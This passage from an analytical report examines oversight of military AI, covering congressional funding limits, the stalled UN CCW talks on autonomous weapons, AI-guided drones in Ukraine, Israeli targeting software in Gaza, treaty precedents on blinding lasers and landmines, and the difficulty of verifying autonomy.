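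But $200 million is less than 0.1 per cent of the Pentagon's annual budget, so members of Congress could easily overlook it. Some of the money for a model may also go through a contractor, as it presumably did when Claude ran inside Maven. And a funding ban can't undo a strike on a wrongly identified target or make analysts forget what they learned from a file on a citizen.

Congress can use the power only if it knows what the department is doing. Members of the relevant committees can ask for classified briefings, which gives them far more access than the public has, but they still depend largely on the department's own answers. Officials and outside sources gave different accounts of how much the military was still using Claude in September. Most oversight of federal AI also takes place within the executive branch. GAO, which audits the government for Congress, counted ten executive branch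 oversight and advisory groups as of July 2025.

Suppliers can be another source of information, but they may be becoming a less useful one. Banner and Backbone's *This Week in Palantalk*, a newsletter about Palantir, reported in early December on an executive order that requires contractors to tell the White House when Congress asks them for information. Contractors may answer more cautiously if they expect the White House to learn of each request. Anthropic was blacklisted within weeks of objecting to how the military had used its model, which gives other suppliers with similar concerns a strong reason to keep quiet.

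## Autonomous weapons and the United Nations talks

Congress can stop a department that deploys AI before the rules exist if it has enough votes, but states that want limits on autonomous weapons can't outvote Russia or the United States, because the main talks run by consensus and some of the governments taking part already use such weapons or are developing them. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The person who launches one may not know exactly what it will strike, or when and where, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). A drone that a pilot steers all the way to its target doesn't qualify, but a landmine arguably does, since it goes off when somebody steps on it.

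### The convention and the 2026 deadline

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that 128 states have joined. Its restrictions are in separate protocols on mines, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers and other weapons. Member states began discussing autonomous weapons in 2014 and then handed the subject to a group of governmental experts, which first met in 2017. From 2023 the group's task was to work out the elements of a possible agreement without deciding whether it would be legally binding.

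The UN General Assembly can't make binding law, but it decides by vote, so no single state can block a resolution. In December 2023 it passed its first resolution on autonomous weapons by 152 votes to 4, with Russia voting against. A year later it voted 166 to 3 to hold consultations in New York. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, says 163 states support a call for negotiations that an Assembly committee approved in October 2026, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

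UN Secretary-General António Guterres set the 2026 deadline. His disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, says he wanted states to negotiate and conclude a binding treaty by the end of the year. *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026), an Associated Press report printed in the Los Angeles Times, describes the deadline as one for starting negotiations. The November conference neither concluded a treaty nor started negotiations on one.

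### How the text weakened

The expert group finished its work in Geneva on 4 September. RTVI's *«Смерть от тысячи порезов»*, a Russian-language summary of a Washington Post investigation, says that American and Russian diplomats spent about 15 hours on the last day removing provisions from the draft. They cut requirements that the weapons work predictably and reliably, a clause on ethical considerations, and a rule that a person must check any target an AI system picks before a strike. The two countries had each brought about ten lawyers, nearly twice as many as other countries, and small delegations couldn't keep up with the amendments.

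The session was closed, so the Post relied on documents and unnamed participants. Neither government answered its questions. But Human Rights Watch, which followed the negotiations, lists some of the same deletions, according to *Όπλα AI χωρίς «φρένο»*, a Cypriot news report by Politis. The draft still recognised that compliance with international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, requires human judgement and control.

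The states' review conference, which could have started treaty negotiations, opened on 16 November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed such negotiations. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, follows the wording through the week:

| When | Wording under discussion |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
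| Thursday evening | Rival wordings for the main provisions, such as "consider and formulate" in place of "negotiate" |
| Friday afternoon | A "framework protocol" to specify and codify existing law, with new rules "where appropriate" |
| Saturday, about 2 a.m. | "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, 3.30 a.m. | "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

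Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, so he could be expected to call the result a setback. But the Associated Press confirms the word "elaborate" and the new date of 2028. ABC Color's *CICR lamenta falta de consenso para negociar acuerdo vinculante de armas autónomas* (2026) reports that the states agreed to open formal negotiations, which goes further than the text, since Russia had reportedly refused that word. Nakamitsu called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible. The expert group may recommend a binding protocol, but adopting one would again require consensus.

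### Who objected, and why

ABC Color names Russia, the United States and Israel as the main opponents of a binding text. Russia has long argued that existing humanitarian law is sufficient. The United States has preferred voluntary commitments, such as its 2023 political declaration on military AI. In September 2026, President Trump told the General Assembly that his country rejected international schemes to control AI. Israel has argued that autonomous weapons might reduce harm to civilians.

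At least one state that uses these weapons is open to rules on them. LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026) lists Ukraine among the countries that supported a protocol or were willing to accept one, although Ukrainian forces have used autonomous drones.

The consensus rule explains most of the November result. Russia could have blocked negotiations even if it had fielded no autonomous weapons, and both Russia and the United States had already resisted a mandate to negotiate at the previous review conference, in December 2021. The failure in Geneva is therefore weak evidence that deployment constrains treaty negotiators. Deployment would matter more if the majority tried to write a treaty in a forum where no state has a veto, and each army had to decide whether to give up weapons it uses.

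### Drones in Ukraine

On 6 July 2026 a small Russian drone crashed into a wall near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and exploded, killing three civilians. Kramer, who investigated the attack for The New York Times, wrote that an experimental AI system had guided the drone. The deaths and the crash are not in doubt, and Nvidia confirmed that the computers in photographs of the recovered drones were its Jetson Orin modules.

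The claim that the drone chose its own target depends on Ukrainian investigators and outside experts. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*, air-defence officials detected no radio traffic from the group of about six drones. The modules were unencrypted, so investigators could read the terrain images used for navigation and the list of objects the software had learned to attack, which included propane tanks. Los Angeles Times' *U.N. warns of ‘moral red line’ on killer robots* (2026) reports that Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who campaigns for limits on such weapons, said the drone had no antenna for a human pilot. These findings support each other, but nearly all the physical evidence came from one side in the war.

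Ruberry (2026) reports in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* that experts believe the three deaths were the first Russia had caused without a human in the loop. Russian operators had directed the drone to a specific petrol station, and the software picked the exact aim point on arrival. Russia could argue that its operators selected the target and the software only steered the drone over the last stretch.

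Ukraine has done something similar. Mykhailo Fedorov, its former defence minister, said that Ukrainian quadcopters in autonomous mode killed Russian soldiers as early as 2024, and that Ukraine had recently tested a fully autonomous system on fuel stores and military equipment in occupied Crimea. A former minister's admission against his country's interest is fairly strong evidence, though it doesn't show how often this happened.

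Partial autonomy is more common. Newser's *Ukraine's AI-Driven Drones* (2026) summarises a New York Times report that both sides have drones that sometimes complete the final seconds of an attack by themselves. The evidence for other weapons is thinner. UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian outlet, cites military intelligence officers who took apart an upgraded Shahed-type drone and believe, from its parts alone, that its Nvidia computer lets it recognise and home in on targets. Activists told the Associated Press that armed forces had used fully autonomous drones in some places but not yet widely.

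Russia is almost certainly fielding these drones because of the war. It would have done so even if no talks had been expected, so this doesn't look like an attempt to forestall a treaty.

### Targeting software in Gaza

The software that Israel used in Gaza helps people choose targets but does not fire weapons. Israel's armed forces have acknowledged using a system called the Gospel to produce targets quickly. ynet's *ברית מפתיעה* says that the army officially treats such systems as decision support, but that their recommendations are becoming harder to distinguish from orders to fire as the time to decide shrinks to seconds.

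The more serious allegations concern a system called Lavender. In April 2024, +972 Magazine and its partner Local Call reported, citing six unnamed intelligence officers, that Lavender had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that officers often spent about 20 seconds on a name before approving a strike. The army denied using an AI system to identify militants. It described the software as a database for cross-checking intelligence and said analysts examine each target independently.

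In both accounts, a person approved the strikes, but the accounts differ on how much thought went into the approval. A treaty limited to weapons that attack without human action would not cover the strikes under either account.

### How weapons in use shape a treaty

A state can keep a weapon by defining the treaty's subject so that the weapon falls outside it. In a 2018 paper, China supported banning autonomous weapons, but described them as systems that nobody can stop once started, that kill indiscriminately and that learn by themselves in ways people don't expect. Hardly any army would want such a weapon, so the ban would restrict armies very little. The US Defense Department's directive defines an autonomous weapon much more broadly, as one that can select and engage targets after activation without further intervention, but it allows such weapons if commanders can exercise "appropriate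 levels of human judgment".

Even the campaigners' definitions allow for existing weapons. For decades, navies have used guns that automatically shoot down incoming missiles, because people react too slowly. The UN and the ICRC want to ban weapons that target people or behave unpredictably, which would not cover most of those guns. That is a sensible limit, but an army that uses drones can now make the same argument. If autonomy in the final seconds of an attack becomes ordinary practice, negotiators may treat it as a guidance feature, as Russia could with the Zaporizhzhia drone, and argue only about what comes before. Armies can extend autonomy in small steps, much as the states in Altman's study took land in small pieces.

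Armies also come to depend on autonomy, mainly because a remotely piloted drone becomes useless if the enemy jams its radio link. IEEE Spectrum's *How Ukraine’s Killer Drones Are Beating Russian Jamming* describes a drone that can locate itself by recognising landmarks such as crossroads, then return home or fly on until it regains its satellite-navigation signal.

Suppose an army launches 100 drones and jamming cuts the link to 70 of them. If half of the other 30 hit their targets, the army gets 15 hits. If software could complete the attack for the 70 and succeed 40 per cent of the time, the army would get another 28 hits, or 43 in total. Under a ban on attacking without a link, it would need almost 290 drones to get the same result. These numbers are invented, but this advantage is why both sides are investing in autonomy. Ryan Jenkins, a philosopher who studies automated war, told the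 Los Angeles Times that once a weapon gives an advantage in battle "it becomes much more difficult for countries to give that up", and that those seeking a ban had basically lost the race.

He may be too pessimistic, because a state with good substitutes for autonomy loses less by accepting a ban. Both armies in Ukraine fly some drones that receive the pilot's commands through a long optical fibre, which radio jamming can't block. The fibre limits a drone's range and can snag, so it replaces only some of what autonomy offers.

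State practice can also affect the law directly through customary international law, which binds states without a treaty. A customary rule arises when states generally behave in a certain way and accept that the law requires or permits it. Although the General Assembly had repeatedly condemned the use of nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice found in its 1996 opinion that no customary ban on them as such had formed, partly because some states still relied on nuclear deterrence. States that use autonomous weapons could make the same argument against a customary ban. Votes for new rules are weaker evidence of a customary ban than they seem, because a state that asks for a ban may appear to concede that none exists.

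The argument is harder to make from secret practice, since other states can't object to conduct they don't know about. Russia hasn't openly claimed a right to let drones choose human targets. 24sata's *Hitna reakcija UN-a i Crvenog križa* reports that in August Guterres and the ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, warned that without specific prohibitions states might adopt practices that weaken the protection humanitarian law is meant to give. That risk grows if the planned instrument only codifies existing law, because states will then argue about what the law already allows, and their own conduct will be part of the evidence. What the law allows also matters within the United States, since the Pentagon wants its AI suppliers to permit all lawful uses.

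### Blinding lasers and landmines

In October 1995 the CCW's members adopted a protocol banning laser weapons specifically designed to blind people permanently. The United States had been developing a portable laser that could damage eyes, and China had displayed one for sale, but no army relied on such a weapon. The United States cancelled its programme that autumn. So the same consensus rule that stopped states in 2026 had allowed a ban in 1995, when they had little to lose by giving up the weapon.

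The protocol was also narrow. It did not ban the lasers that armies already used to measure distances and guide bombs, even if these blinded somebody by accident. The case supports the view that early action is easier, but it also helped that negotiators could define the banned weapon precisely. ynet points out that autonomy is software inside existing drones, cruise missiles and gun turrets, so there is no single device to ban.

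Landmines are a harder test for the thesis, since armies had laid tens of millions of them before anyone banned them. CCW talks in 1996 produced only tighter restrictions. Canada then invited willing states to write a treaty outside the convention, and in 1997 they agreed on a complete ban on anti-personnel mines. More than 160 states have joined and have destroyed over 55 million stockpiled mines. Many gave up a weapon that their generals considered useful, so mass deployment doesn't rule out a ban.

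But the United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan never joined. The treaty has also been weakest near Russia. In 2025 Finland, Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania decided to withdraw, citing the Russian threat, and Ukraine announced that it was suspending its obligations. A state that gives up a weapon its neighbour keeps has a strong reason to reverse that decision when war looks likely.

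Løvold thinks supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons must now look outside the CCW. With 163 states in favour of negotiations, they could probably write a strong text, but Russia, the United States and Israel would be unlikely to sign it. Ukraine would then have to choose between the treaty and a weapon that Russia uses against it. A treaty could still stop most other armies from buying such weapons and discourage companies from supplying them, as the mine ban did. Suppliers would be harder to influence this time, because a drone maker can use ordinary parts. Nvidia sells versions of its Jetson Orin computer to students and start-ups from $249, and says it can't track the devices after sale.

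### Why outsiders can't see autonomy

A mine is recognisable when somebody digs it up, and doctors can recognise the eye injuries a laser causes. Autonomous drones are harder to identify because a drone that finishes an attack by itself can look identical to one that waits for a pilot's command. A software update can also make a piloted drone autonomous overnight. Counting the drones in a warehouse would not show an inspector which ones could choose targets. An Nvidia computer does not prove autonomy either, since it can also process video or help with navigation.

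The Zaporizhzhia investigators succeeded because the Russians had left the code readable. If it had been encrypted, they probably would not have found the list of target types. The missing antenna and the lack of radio traffic would still have been evidence, but a drone with a working antenna can also attack without using it. In 2021 a UN panel on Libya reported that Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones had been used against retreating forces, and described them as able to attack without a link to an operator. The panel gave no proof that any of the drones had attacked that way.

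Targeting software is harder still to judge from outside, because outsiders would need to know how carefully a person reviewed each recommendation. The Washington Post reported that American forces used Anthropic's model to identify nearly 1,000 targets on the first day of the war with Iran. One officer working without a break would have had about 86 seconds to review each target, while twenty officers dividing the work would have had nearly half an hour. Outsiders can learn little about the review from the number of targets unless the military also discloses how many people checked them.

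In 2013 the physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed a partial remedy. A state would keep a record of the data and commands behind each strike and give a treaty body only a hash (a digital fingerprint) of that record. If somebody later questioned a strike, the state could open the record, and the hash would prove that nobody had altered it since. The method protects military secrets, but it works only for strikes a state admits to, and a determined state could fabricate a record before registering the hash. The weapons would also have to keep detailed logs. Human Rights Watch reports that negotiators removed traceability, among other concepts, from the September draft.

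The protocol banning blinding lasers has no inspectors either, and states have largely respected it, probably because they had little to gain by cheating. A state could gain a great deal by cheating on a ban on autonomous drones, and its enemy might have only wreckage to prove it. Meanwhile, Zaporizhzhia's defenders have put up about 240 miles of anti-drone netting and propped plastic sheets around propane tanks to confuse the drones' image recognition.
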